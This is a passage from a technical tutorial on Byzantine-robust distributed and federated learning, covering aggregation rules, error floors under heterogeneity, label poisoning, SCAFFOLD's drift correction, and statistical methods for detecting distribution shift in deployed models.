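Momentum is a running average of past gradients. Ordinary training programs often use it for speed, but Karimireddy and colleagues use it to make false reports easier to detect. Each worker keeps its own momentum $m_i$. After computing its mini-batch gradient $g_i$, it updates the momentum to $(1-\beta)g_i + \beta m_i$, where β is between 0 and 1, and sends the new momentum to the server instead of the gradient. The server then applies a robust rule to the momenta.

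With β = 0.9, each momentum is mostly an average of the last ten or so gradients. In the one-parameter example, this lowers the standard deviation of the honest workers' noise from 1 to about 0.23. A worker that keeps subtracting 1 is now more than four standard deviations from the true gradient. To stay as hard to detect as before, the Byzantine workers have to subtract 0.23 instead of 1, which moves the median by only 0.07.

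The server still has no memory, but the workers' messages now contain the history. The theorem therefore no longer applies, because swapping two workers' gradients in one round changes what both send in later rounds.

A momentum also contains gradients that the worker computed at older parameters, so β can be close to 1 only if the model moves slowly. In the proof, 1 − β is proportional to the step size, and both shrink as the planned number of rounds T grows. The noise in the momenta then shrinks towards zero as well. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient over the run is at most

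$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{f}{n}\right)}.$$

This bound approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but Byzantine workers slow its decrease. With 100 workers, the bracketed term is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.11 if the server has to allow for ten Byzantine ones, so reaching the same value of the bound takes about eleven times as many rounds.

The proof holds only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. If a different group can be Byzantine in each round, the earlier lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which would stop an attacker from returning under new names. Registration would not help with hardware faults that affect a different machine each time.

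### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with their own aggregation rule, centered clipping. The server starts from a guess v, normally its output from the previous round, and chooses a radius τ. It subtracts v from each worker's message, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, and adds the average of the resulting differences to v.

Of the seven workers from the previous section, five send values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two send −10. With v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, the honest differences from v are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The server shortens the two Byzantine differences from −10.9 to −0.5 each. The average of all seven is −0.07, so the output is 0.83. It would be the same if the attackers had sent −10,000,000, since no worker can move the output by more than τ/n.

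The rule processes each update once per pass and never compares workers with one another, so it needs much less computation than Krum when there are many workers. It also gives every worker some influence, including those with unusual gradients.

But its proven guarantee is weak and applies only if at most a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, which rules out the example above. When exactly a tenth are Byzantine, the bound on the squared error is 400 times the mean squared distance between two honest updates, or about 800 times their variance. The trimmed mean's bound at the same share is 0.84 times the variance. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to make their constants small, so the rule's actual error may be far below its bound.

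Centered clipping stores its last output but not which worker sent each update, so without momentum it is still permutation-invariant and has the same error floor as the other rules. The operator also has to choose τ to suit the spread of the honest updates, because the server clips honest updates if τ is too small and lets larger false ones through if it is too large.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

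Momentum doesn't help with heterogeneity. A hospital that treats mostly children computes different gradients from one that treats mostly pensioners, and averaging each hospital's gradients over a month makes the difference clearer.

Attackers can exploit differences between workers' data without fabricating messages. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced the mimic attack, in which all Byzantine workers copy the messages of one honest worker. A filter can't catch the copies because the original messages are genuine. The copies make that worker's data look more common than it is. In a test with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, Krum's accuracy on handwritten digits was 90% when all workers had similar data and 37% when their data differed. Plain averaging reached about 93% in both cases.

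Bucketing, a remedy for differing data, makes the updates more alike before the server aggregates them. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1, 50 send +1, and one Byzantine worker sends +1. The Byzantine update moves the median from 0 to +1. With buckets of two, about half the buckets contain one of each value and average 0, so the median of the averages is almost certainly 0.

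The expected squared distance between honest updates falls by a factor of s. But one Byzantine worker can corrupt its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise by the same factor. If 6 of 20 workers are Byzantine, buckets of two can leave 6 bad averages out of 10, and no rule can tolerate a bad majority. The proofs for the two medians allow buckets of two only if at most about a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

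The result of bucketing also depends on chance. If four workers send −1, −1, +1 and +1, the shuffle has a one-in-three chance of pairing equal values, which leaves the averages as far apart as the original updates. Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing for this reason and propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the averages.

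When two of the seven workers send −10, the five values nearest to each honest value are the five honest ones, so mixing turns each honest value into their average, 1.0. Each −10 becomes −3.46, because its five nearest values include three honest ones. The median of the mixed values is 1.0, exactly the honest average. In the example with 101 workers, mixing turns each +1 into 0.02 and each −1 into 0, which reduces the median's error from 1 to 0.02.

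Mixing can also make matters slightly worse. If the two attackers send 0.8 instead of −10, the median alone gives 0.9, but the median after mixing gives 0.86. What Allouah and colleagues prove is a bound on the worst case. If a rule has coefficient κ, then with mixing it has a coefficient of at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For 101 workers and f = 1, this lowers the coordinate-wise median's coefficient to at most about 0.41, compared with at least 1 without mixing. But the fraction in front is below 1 only when f is less than n/9. For 20 workers and f = 4, the fraction is 2, so the bound is worse after mixing than before.

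The method seems to work better than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and very different data on each worker. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the trimmed mean reached 27% accuracy alone, 43% with bucketing and 79% with mixing. Training without Byzantine workers reached 98%. Each figure is the highest accuracy at any point in the run, which makes methods whose accuracy later falls look better than they are.

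### The floor that heterogeneity leaves

A short calculation shows why some error must remain. Let ∇f be the gradient of the honest workers' average loss, computed on all their data and so free of noise. Suppose that the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and ∇f never exceeds G². Training comes to rest when the aggregation rule outputs zero. At that point the rule's error is ∇f itself, so the definition of κ gives

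$$\|\nabla f\|^2 \le \kappa G^2 .$$

Allouah and colleagues prove nearly the same for actual training runs, where the squared gradient falls to at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T. Conversely, Karimireddy and colleagues show in the bucketing paper that, for some sets of honest losses, every algorithm leaves a squared gradient of at least the order of (f/n)G². This is because the server can't distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest worker with rare data, however long training lasts.

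A single constant G is often too restrictive. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) illustrates this with least-squares regression. Suppose two honest workers have gradients θ and 3θ for a parameter θ. Their average is 2θ, and each differs from it by θ. This difference grows with θ, so no constant G can bound it, even though θ = 0 is the best value for both workers.

The more general condition, (G,B)-dissimilarity, lets the differences grow with the gradient. The average squared distance between honest gradients and ∇f may be as large as

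$$G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f\|^2 .$$

In the example, θ² is a quarter of (2θ)², so G = 0 and B² = 1/4. Roughly, G measures how far apart the workers' best models are, and B measures how differently their gradients scale. Repeating the calculation for the point where training comes to rest gives

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 \le \kappa\left(G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f\|^2\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\nabla f\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

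provided that κB² is less than 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the floor disappears when G = 0 and B is small enough, so training can reach the optimum despite Byzantine workers. They argue that large neural networks usually satisfy G = 0 because one model can fit every worker's data. No model can do so when honest workers' data conflict, as when two hospitals label the same scan differently.

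Ruan and colleagues prove how noise and heterogeneity combine. Without momentum, the floor is of the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\sigma^2 + \kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

With worker momentum, the σ² term disappears and κG²/(1 − κB²) remains. If the noise variance is nine times G², momentum lowers the floor by a factor of ten, but after that neither longer training nor more momentum lowers it further. (One formula in their comparison of the two methods swaps G and B. The theorems have them the right way round.)

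They also prove that both floors are unavoidable in any guarantee derived from κ alone. For any values of κ, G and B with κB² below 1, they construct a training problem and an aggregation rule that together have an error of this order. The rule is designed to do as much harm as κ allows by adding a small error in the same direction in every round. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, might still do better than the guarantee based on its κ.

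For a limit on all algorithms, Ruan and colleagues cite *Robust Distributed Learning*, which gives a minimum error of order

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

The expression κG²/(1 − κB²) equals this bound when κ has its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f). An aggregation rule with that κ, combined with momentum, would therefore perform about as well as any method can.

### How many Byzantine workers are too many

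The floor formula makes sense only while κB² is below 1. Substituting the smallest possible κ gives

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}\,B^2 < 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad fB^2 < n-2f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, the share of Byzantine workers at which no guarantee holds. When B = 0, it is 1/2, the familiar limit for any robust rule. It falls to 1/3 when B² = 1 and to 1/4 when B² = 2.

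The floor becomes very high well before that point. With 20 workers, doubling the number of Byzantine workers f from 4 to 8 raises the smallest possible κ sixfold, from 4/12 = 1/3 to 8/4 = 2. The table gives the floor on the squared gradient as a multiple of G², leaving out constant factors.

| f out of 20 | Smallest κ | Floor if B² = 0 | Floor if B² = 0.4 | Floor if B² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
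| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 | no guarantee |

The known rules tolerate a smaller B² because their proven κ is higher than the minimum. For 20 workers and f = 4, the proven bound on κ for the coordinate-wise median is 7.11, so its guarantee requires B² to be below 0.14. The bound for the trimmed mean is 2.67, which allows B² up to about 0.37. A rule with the minimum κ would allow any B² below 3.

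Because f is the number of faults the server prepares for, part of this error arises even when every worker is honest. In the earlier proof of the smallest possible κ, n − f workers send 0 and f send 1, and the rule must output 0. If all n workers are honest, the squared error is f/(n − f) times the variance, or a quarter of the variance for n = 20 and f = 4. Ruan and colleagues mention this lower limit as a trade-off built into robust aggregation.

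Experiments on handwritten digits, with 17 honest workers and no attack, also tested the predictions. When the workers had very different data and used large mini-batches, robust training did worse than plain averaging, with or without momentum. When they had similar data but computed each gradient on a single image, robust training with momentum did almost as well as plain averaging. The proofs assume one gradient step per round. If clients take several, client drift adds to the differences, and federated learning has separate corrections for that.

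### Learning from a stream of data

In online learning, data keep arriving and the model has to be used while it trains. At each step, the server commits to parameters $w_t$ before the workers observe the loss. The usual measure of success is regret, the total loss over T steps minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per step shrinks to zero. Without Byzantine workers, standard methods for convex losses achieve regret of order √T, or log T if the losses curve strongly enough.

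Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, prove that with Byzantine workers and robust rules, regret can grow in proportion to T. Their example has three workers, of whom the third is Byzantine. The honest workers' losses at every step are

$$\tfrac12(w-\sigma)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(w+\sigma)^2 .$$

Here σ measures disagreement between the workers rather than noise. Worker 1's loss is lowest at w = σ, and worker 2's is lowest at w = −σ. Their average loss, ½(w² + σ²), reaches its minimum of σ²/2 at w = 0.

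Suppose that training starts at w = σ. Each worker takes a gradient step of size η and sends the resulting parameter. Worker 1 is already at its optimum and sends σ, while worker 2 sends σ − 2ησ. The Byzantine worker copies worker 1 and sends σ. The geometric median of the three values is σ, so the model does not move. The same thing happens at every later step. The average honest loss stays at σ², which is σ²/2 more than necessary, and after T steps the regret is

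$$\frac{\sigma^2 T}{2}.$$

The argument does not need the convenient starting point. If training starts from w = 0, the Byzantine worker can copy worker 1 in every round, and the median will follow worker 1 towards σ.

The result agrees with the floor for ordinary training. With n = 3 and f = 1, the smallest possible κ is 1, and here G² = σ² and B = 0, so the predicted floor for the squared gradient is σ². At w = σ, the gradient of the average honest loss is σ, so its square equals the predicted floor. Regret grows linearly because the error associated with this floor recurs at every step.

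Dong and colleagues call the setting an adversarial environment because their upper bound allows the losses to change from step to step, but the losses in the example never change. The example shows the harm from disagreement among honest workers when one Byzantine worker exploits it, and is not evidence about data drift or concept drift.

Their positive result requires momentum and honest losses that are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Expected regret is then of order √T with a suitable constant step size, or log T if the step size shrinks over time. If either condition fails, regret can be linear in T. With momentum but the same two conflicting losses, it is still σ²T/2. For independent draws without momentum, suppose that at each step each honest worker tosses a coin to choose between the two losses, and the Byzantine worker always acts as if it had drawn the first.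 The median then follows the first loss three quarters of the time, w averages σ/2, and regret is at least σ²T/8.

The positive result assumes a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover drift either. Regret against a single best model is also a poor measure when the right answer changes, since no one model is good throughout. Momentum might slow adaptation, because it retains gradients from before the change. All of these theorems assume strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

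### When only the labels can be wrong

Most of the results so far allow a Byzantine worker to send anything. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a weaker attacker, who can change the labels on a worker's data but not the worker's program. For example, some users of an email system might mark spam as "not spam" to corrupt its filter. Their machines still correctly compute and send the gradients for these labels.

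The theorem depends on an assumption of bounded disturbance, that a poisoned worker's gradient is never further than some number A from the honest average. The plain average of all n workers then misses the honest average by at most (f/n)A, since the poisoned workers make up only f/n of it. Once momentum has dealt with the noise, the floor on the squared gradient is of order

$$\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2 A^2 .$$

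The corresponding floor for a robust rule is ρ²ξ², where ξ is the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the average of the honest workers' gradients. This means ξ is not directly comparable with G, which averages over workers. The coefficient ρ has the same role as κ, and for any rule it is at least the smaller of f/(n − 2f) and 1.

Which floor is lower depends on A and ξ. Suppose they are equal. If 10% of workers are poisoned, the floor is 0.01A² for the plain average and about 0.016A² for the best possible robust rule. If 40% are poisoned, the floors are 0.16A² and A². Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm without information about which workers are poisoned can guarantee less than the order of (f/n)² times the smaller of A² and ξ². The plain average is therefore order-optimal when honest data differ so much that A is no larger than the order of ξ, meaning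 that no such algorithm can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor.

This is consistent with the proof that a single worker can move the plain average anywhere. That worker's update can be arbitrarily far from the honest ones, so no finite A bounds the distance. With label poisoning the distance is limited, because labels have only a limited effect on a gradient. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. These differences lie between −1 and 1 whatever the label is, and the attacker can't change the input. Peng and colleagues prove bounded disturbance for this classifier. For neural networks they only measured the disturbance, and found A bounded in their tests on two image datasets.

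Those tests used ten workers, one of them poisoned. When each worker held images of a single class, the plain mean was the most accurate method, although it was less accurate than training without an attack. With softmax regression on identically distributed data, the mean was the least accurate. So even when only labels are corrupted, the better method depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. Researchers dispute how often real attackers are limited to corrupting labels. Hardware faults can break that assumption, for example when a memory error makes one entry of an update enormous.

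## The mathematics of drift and its detection

Client drift pulls the server's model away from the optimum of the clients' average loss. An example with two clients and a single parameter w is enough to calculate the distance.

### Two clients with different losses

Suppose client 1 has the loss ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and client 2 has the loss (9/2)(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Their gradients are w and 9(w − 1), so the gradient of the average loss is 5w − 4.5, which is zero at w = 0.9. This joint optimum is closer to client 2's optimum because client 2's loss curves nine times as sharply.

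If both clients train until they stop improving, they return 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5. The average loss there is 0.625, compared with 0.225 at 0.9. Another round changes nothing, because each client starts from 0.5 and goes back to its own optimum. A fully trained model shows where the client's optimum is but not how steeply the loss rises around it, and the joint optimum depends on both.

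Stopping earlier helps. Each local step of size η multiplies client 1's distance from 0 by 1 − η and client 2's distance from 1 by 1 − 9η. After K steps these factors are $a = (1-\eta)^K$ and $b = (1-9\eta)^K$. Training comes to rest where the average of the two local models equals the model they started from, which is at

$$w = \frac{1-b}{(1-a)+(1-b)} .$$

With η = 0.1, one local step gives exactly 0.9, two give 0.84, and ten give 0.61. Cutting the step size to 0.01 raises the ten-step result to 0.86. *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (2021) cites a general result that, for quadratic losses, the gap is at most of order η(K − 1). Clients can therefore close the gap by gradually shrinking their steps, but smaller steps slow training. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for some losses, Federated Averaging with two or more local steps still has an error of at least order G²/(μR²)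 after R rounds, where G measures the differences between clients and μ the curvature of the loss.

Client drift may be milder in practice than this example suggests. Averaging keeps the model at the joint optimum if the clients' updates there cancel, even if the individual updates aren't zero. In the example they don't cancel, because full training from 0.9 moves client 1 by −0.9 and client 2 by only +0.1. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) reports that the average update at the optimum was very close to zero on two realistic tasks, although the clients' data differed.

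### Correcting client drift with SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, the algorithm of Karimireddy and colleagues, adds a correction to every local step. Each client i keeps a control variate $c_i$, a vector that estimates its own gradient at the server's model, and the server keeps the average c of these vectors. Starting from the server's model, the client repeatedly updates its local model y by

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\,\bigl(g_i(y) - c_i + c\bigr),$$

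where $g_i(y)$ is its local gradient. Subtracting $c_i$ removes the pull towards the client's own optimum, and adding c replaces it with the pull towards the joint one.

Suppose the server's model in the example is already at 0.9, and the control variates are exact. Then $c_1 = 0.9$, $c_2 = -0.9$ and $c = 0$. Client 1's gradient minus its control variate is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and client 2's is also zero. The model therefore stays at 0.9 for any number of local steps.

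Training doesn't always reach 0.9, because the correction is exact only at the server's model and becomes less accurate as a client moves away from it. With η = 0.1 and control variates computed afresh at the start of each round, two local steps cut the distance to 0.9 by a factor of 4 per round, and three cut it by a factor of 22, but ten cut it by only about 9%. If the clients train to convergence in each round, the server's model goes from 0 to 2.5, then to −1.94, then to 5.96, and diverges.

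How quickly it does so depends on the differences in curvature. Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity*, prove that for convex losses and exact gradients, the excess loss after R rounds is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{L}{K} + \delta\right)\frac{D^2}{R}.$$

L is the largest curvature of any client's loss, δ measures how far the clients' curvatures are from their average, and D is the initial distance to the optimum. Extra local steps help until their number, K, reaches about L/δ. In the example, L = 9 and δ = 4, so the useful number of local steps is two or three. The proof covers control variates that are one round old, which let each client send its model and control variate in one message. With this delay, the method tolerates fewer local steps, and in the example it diverges with ten.

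*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) shows that SCAFFOLD still has a small bias when gradients are noisy, and that the size of this bias does not depend on the number of clients. The variance of the server's model falls in proportion to the number of clients, up to a limit.

The method needs extra memory because every client has to keep a model-sized vector between rounds. A phone that takes part only once gets little benefit from storing one. Tovmasvan and colleagues prove that refreshing control variates only for the clients taking part can cancel some of the gain from local steps, even when all clients have identical losses.

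The standard version of SCAFFOLD doubles communication because it sends control variates along with models. Baumgart, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Federated Learning Algorithms Are Created Equal*, measured 308 MB in each direction for one client over 100 rounds, compared with 154 MB for Federated Averaging. In a test with 100 clients, SCAFFOLD also took 34% longer for the same number of rounds. Without gradient clipping, which limits the size of updates, all ten runs on strongly differing data lost more than half their accuracy within a single round at some point. Cutting the step size to about a third prevented this.

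Clients can avoid the extra upload. In the cheaper of the two versions that Karimireddy and colleagues describe, the change in a client's control variate is

$$\frac{w - y_i}{K\eta} - c,$$

where w is the server's model and $y_i$ the client's final one. The server already knows w and c, so it can calculate this change from the model update alone. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent form of SCAFFOLD with one upload per client and round.

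SCAFFOLD offers no protection against Byzantine clients. The server computes its control variate c as a plain average of the clients' control variates, so one false control variate can distort every honest client's local steps.

### Splitting the joint distribution

Data drift and concept drift concern the data themselves. The probability of seeing an input x together with the correct answer y is

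$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Data drift changes the first factor, and concept drift changes the second.

Papers on federated learning sometimes divide the subject differently. *STORMGUIDE-FL* (Röder and Schleif, 2026) separates differences between clients from changes over time within one client. Its definition of concept drift covers only P(x), which makes it data drift by the factorization above. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) also considers changes in P(y) and in P(x|y). If more customers write about repairs, for example, P(y) changes even though repair letters look the same as before. The mix of letters usually changes too, so this shift tends to be visible in the inputs.

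Data drift can lower a model's accuracy even if the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a plant app identifies 95% of summer photographs correctly and 70% of winter ones. If 80% of the photographs are from summer, its overall accuracy is 90%. If that share falls to 20%, overall accuracy falls to 75%. If the app did equally well in both seasons, the same drift would not change its overall accuracy.

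### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

No monitor that receives only inputs can detect a change confined to P(y|x). Let the monitor examine m independent inputs, and let $A(x_1,\dots,x_m)$ be the probability that it raises an alarm after seeing them. The overall probability of an alarm is

$$\int A(x_1,\dots,x_m)\,P(x_1)\cdots P(x_m)\,dx_1\cdots dx_m .$$

The probability that an input monitor raises an alarm depends on P(x) and not on P(y|x), so it stays the same if only P(y|x) changes. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm in 5% of cases even if every correct answer has been reversed.

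The model's predictions and confidence scores can't reveal a change in P(y|x), because they also depend only on x. A larger sample or a better test doesn't help either. The monitor must therefore obtain some labels, or its designer must assume that harmful changes in P(y|x) always come with some visible change in the inputs.

### How many labels a small drop takes

Suppose a model's accuracy has long been 0.90 and falls to 0.87. With m labelled cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

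$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{m}} .$$

For 100 cases the standard error is 0.03, so the fall is only one standard error and looks like chance. For 1,000 cases it is about 0.0095, so the fall is about three standard errors.

Three standard errors is a common threshold, often called three sigma. At this threshold, a one-sided test, which reacts only to falls, raises an alarm by chance alone about 0.135% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 0.87, the test detects it about 4% of the time with 100 labels, 56% with 1,000 and 90% with 2,000. Labels may also arrive late. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only months or years after the model's prediction.

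A provider with 100 replicas that tests each one every hour runs 2,400 tests a day, so a 0.135% false-alarm rate produces about 3.2 false alarms a day. This average holds even if the tests aren't independent. If all replicas receive the same unusually hard questions, the false alarms will come in bursts, but the long-run average will be the same.

The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day to 5%, each of the 2,400 tests must have a false-alarm probability of about 0.00002, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.1 standard errors. The higher threshold delays detection. To detect the fall to 0.87 about half the time, a replica needs 900 labels at a threshold of three standard errors and about 1,700 at 4.1. At 100 labels an hour, the wait rises from nine hours to seventeen.

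Pooling the replicas' labels avoids this delay if all the replicas change together, as after a software update. The 100 replicas produce 10,000 labels an hour, so the standard error of the pooled accuracy is 0.003 and the fall is ten standard errors. A single pooled test, in place of 100 separate ones, detects the fall within the hour. But if only one replica develops a fault, pooled accuracy falls by 0.0003, a tenth of a standard error. A provider therefore needs both a pooled test for common changes and separate tests for faults in individual replicas.

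Pooling over time has a similar drawback. A daily test of each replica on 2,400 labels produces about one false alarm a week across the fleet, and a three-point fall is nearly five standard errors. But a replica that fails in the morning may go on giving worse answers until the next day's test.

### Error-rate tests and adaptive windows

The drift detection method (DDM) of Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) tests a model as labelled cases arrive one at a time:

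1. After i cases, the monitor calculates the share of errors so far, $p_i$, and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. It remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest.
3. When $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, it issues a warning and begins storing new cases.
4. When $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, it declares drift, and the developer trains a new model on the stored cases.

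DDM is simple and needs little memory, but it needs a label for every case it counts. It can also be slow to detect drift, because $p_i$ is an average over the whole history. Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then rises to 13%. If errors arrive at exactly the new rate, DDM needs about 3,750 more labelled cases before it declares drift.

DDM has no proven limit on false alarms. Its threshold resembles a three-sigma test, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.135% when it is run once and planned in advance. But DDM applies the threshold after every case and compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, so that rate doesn't apply.

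Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Bifet and Gavaldà proposed in 2007, forgets old data when they no longer match new data. The monitor keeps a window of recent results, with 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. After each new result, it considers the possible ways to split the window into an older part with $m_0$ results and a newer part with $m_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

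$$\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{m_0}+\frac1{m_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(m_0+m_1)}{\alpha}},$$

it discards the oldest results and repeats the check. During quiet periods the window grows and the monitor becomes sensitive to small changes. After a sudden change, the window shrinks to the recent results.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of bounded numbers strays far from its expected value. The logarithm includes the window's length to account for the many possible splits. If the error rate has stayed constant, the chance that the monitor shrinks the window at any one step is at most α. This guarantee holds for finite samples, but it applies to each step separately, so false alarms can still accumulate over a long stream.

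The guarantee requires far more data than a rough test does. With α = 0.05, each side of a split needs about 16,400 labelled cases before the difference between average error rates of 10% and 13% exceeds the threshold. A sharper formula that uses the variance of the errors reduces this to about 7,000. ADWIN can also detect data drift in a single bounded input, such as the brightness of an image, without labels.

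### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could have come from the same distribution. One common measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity function k, or kernel. The Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-z\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones. The scale σ sets what counts as close. For reference inputs x, x′ and recent inputs z, z′, the squared discrepancy is

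$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z).$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within the reference inputs and within the recent inputs to the average similarity between the two sets. Suppose similarity is measured by a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, all reference inputs are 0, and all recent inputs are 1. The similarity is then 1 within each set and about 0.607 between them, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79. With a Gaussian kernel, the exact value, calculated from the full distributions rather than samples, is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

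Finite samples always show some difference, so the monitor needs a threshold. To set it, the monitor mixes the two sets, divides them at random, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. The monitor raises an alarm if the original discrepancy is among the largest 5%. When all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the false-alarm probability of a single test is at most 5%. Repeating the test every hour requires the same correction as before.

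The test uses no labels, so it cannot detect a change in P(y|x) alone. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a detected difference does not show that the model has become worse. With enough inputs, the test also detects differences too small to matter.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), monitors generally detected shifts in satellite and aerial images more often with larger windows, but larger windows take longer to fill. Some tests needed much less data than others. One based on the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares cumulative distributions, had high detection rates even with the smallest window.

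### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale allows a monitor to check for drift after every case without losing control of false alarms. It works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed:

1. The monitor gives each case a score for how unusual it is, such as the model's loss on that case.
2. It calculates p, the share of cases so far whose scores are at least as high, breaking ties at random.
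3. Starting with a capital of 1, it multiplies the capital by a betting function of p whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1.
4. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches a fixed threshold.

Without drift, every order of the cases is equally likely, so the newest case is equally likely to have any rank. The values of p are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which makes the game fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a starting capital of 1 ever reaches 1/α in a fair game is at most α. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the monitor.

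For example, let the betting function be 1/(2√p). An unusual case with p = 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, while a completely ordinary one with p = 1 halves it. Three cases in a row with p = 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

This simple bet is slow to detect drift after a long period without it. Without drift, the capital shrinks by about 18% per case on a typical run, so after 100 cases it is around 4 × 10⁻⁹. The monitor would then need fifteen cases with p = 0.01 to raise an alarm, instead of three. It can restart the bet whenever the capital gets low, but then the guarantee no longer covers the monitor's whole life and only limits how often false alarms occur on average. The evidence also fades if the alarm comes too late, because cases from after the drift join the comparison group and new ones eventually look normal.

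Whether the monitor needs labels depends on the score it tracks. If the score is the model's loss, the monitor needs the correct answer for each case and can detect concept drift. If the score measures only how unusual an input is, the monitor needs no labels but detects only data drift. In both cases, an alarm means that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless.

### Detecting only harmful shift

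Recent work on sequential detection tries to raise an alarm only when a model gets worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas laid much of the groundwork in 2022 with supervised risk monitoring, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe and extend in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The monitor calculates an upper limit U₀ for the model's error before deployment and a lower limit Lₜ for its average error since then. It raises an alarm when

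$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the deterioration the operator is willing to tolerate. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the false-alarm guarantee covers the whole period, as it does with a conformal martingale. Here a false alarm means one raised while the average error is within the tolerated range. A harmless change in the inputs does not count as a reason for an alarm.

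Labels are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues use provisional labels from another model and correct the result with a few true labels. Suppose the error rate measured against provisional labels is 8% on a large unlabelled set. On a small labelled set, it is 7% against the provisional labels and 10% against the true ones. The monitor adds the 3-point difference to 8% and estimates an error rate of 11%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the provisional labels are, provided that both sets come from the same distribution, but better provisional labels make it less noisy.

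In a test on images with gradually increasing noise, the new monitor received one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images per step. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the fully supervised one at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none during the test. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the new and fully supervised monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. These gains are modest, and the monitors had a generous overall false-alarm allowance of 25%. A stricter allowance would lengthen the delays.

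Averaging the error over the whole period since deployment delays detection further. Suppose a model runs normally for 1,000 steps, its error then rises by 3 points, and the operator tolerates a rise of 1 point. The average crosses the limit only at step 1,500, even with exact error measurements. The method therefore suits lasting deterioration better than short failures.

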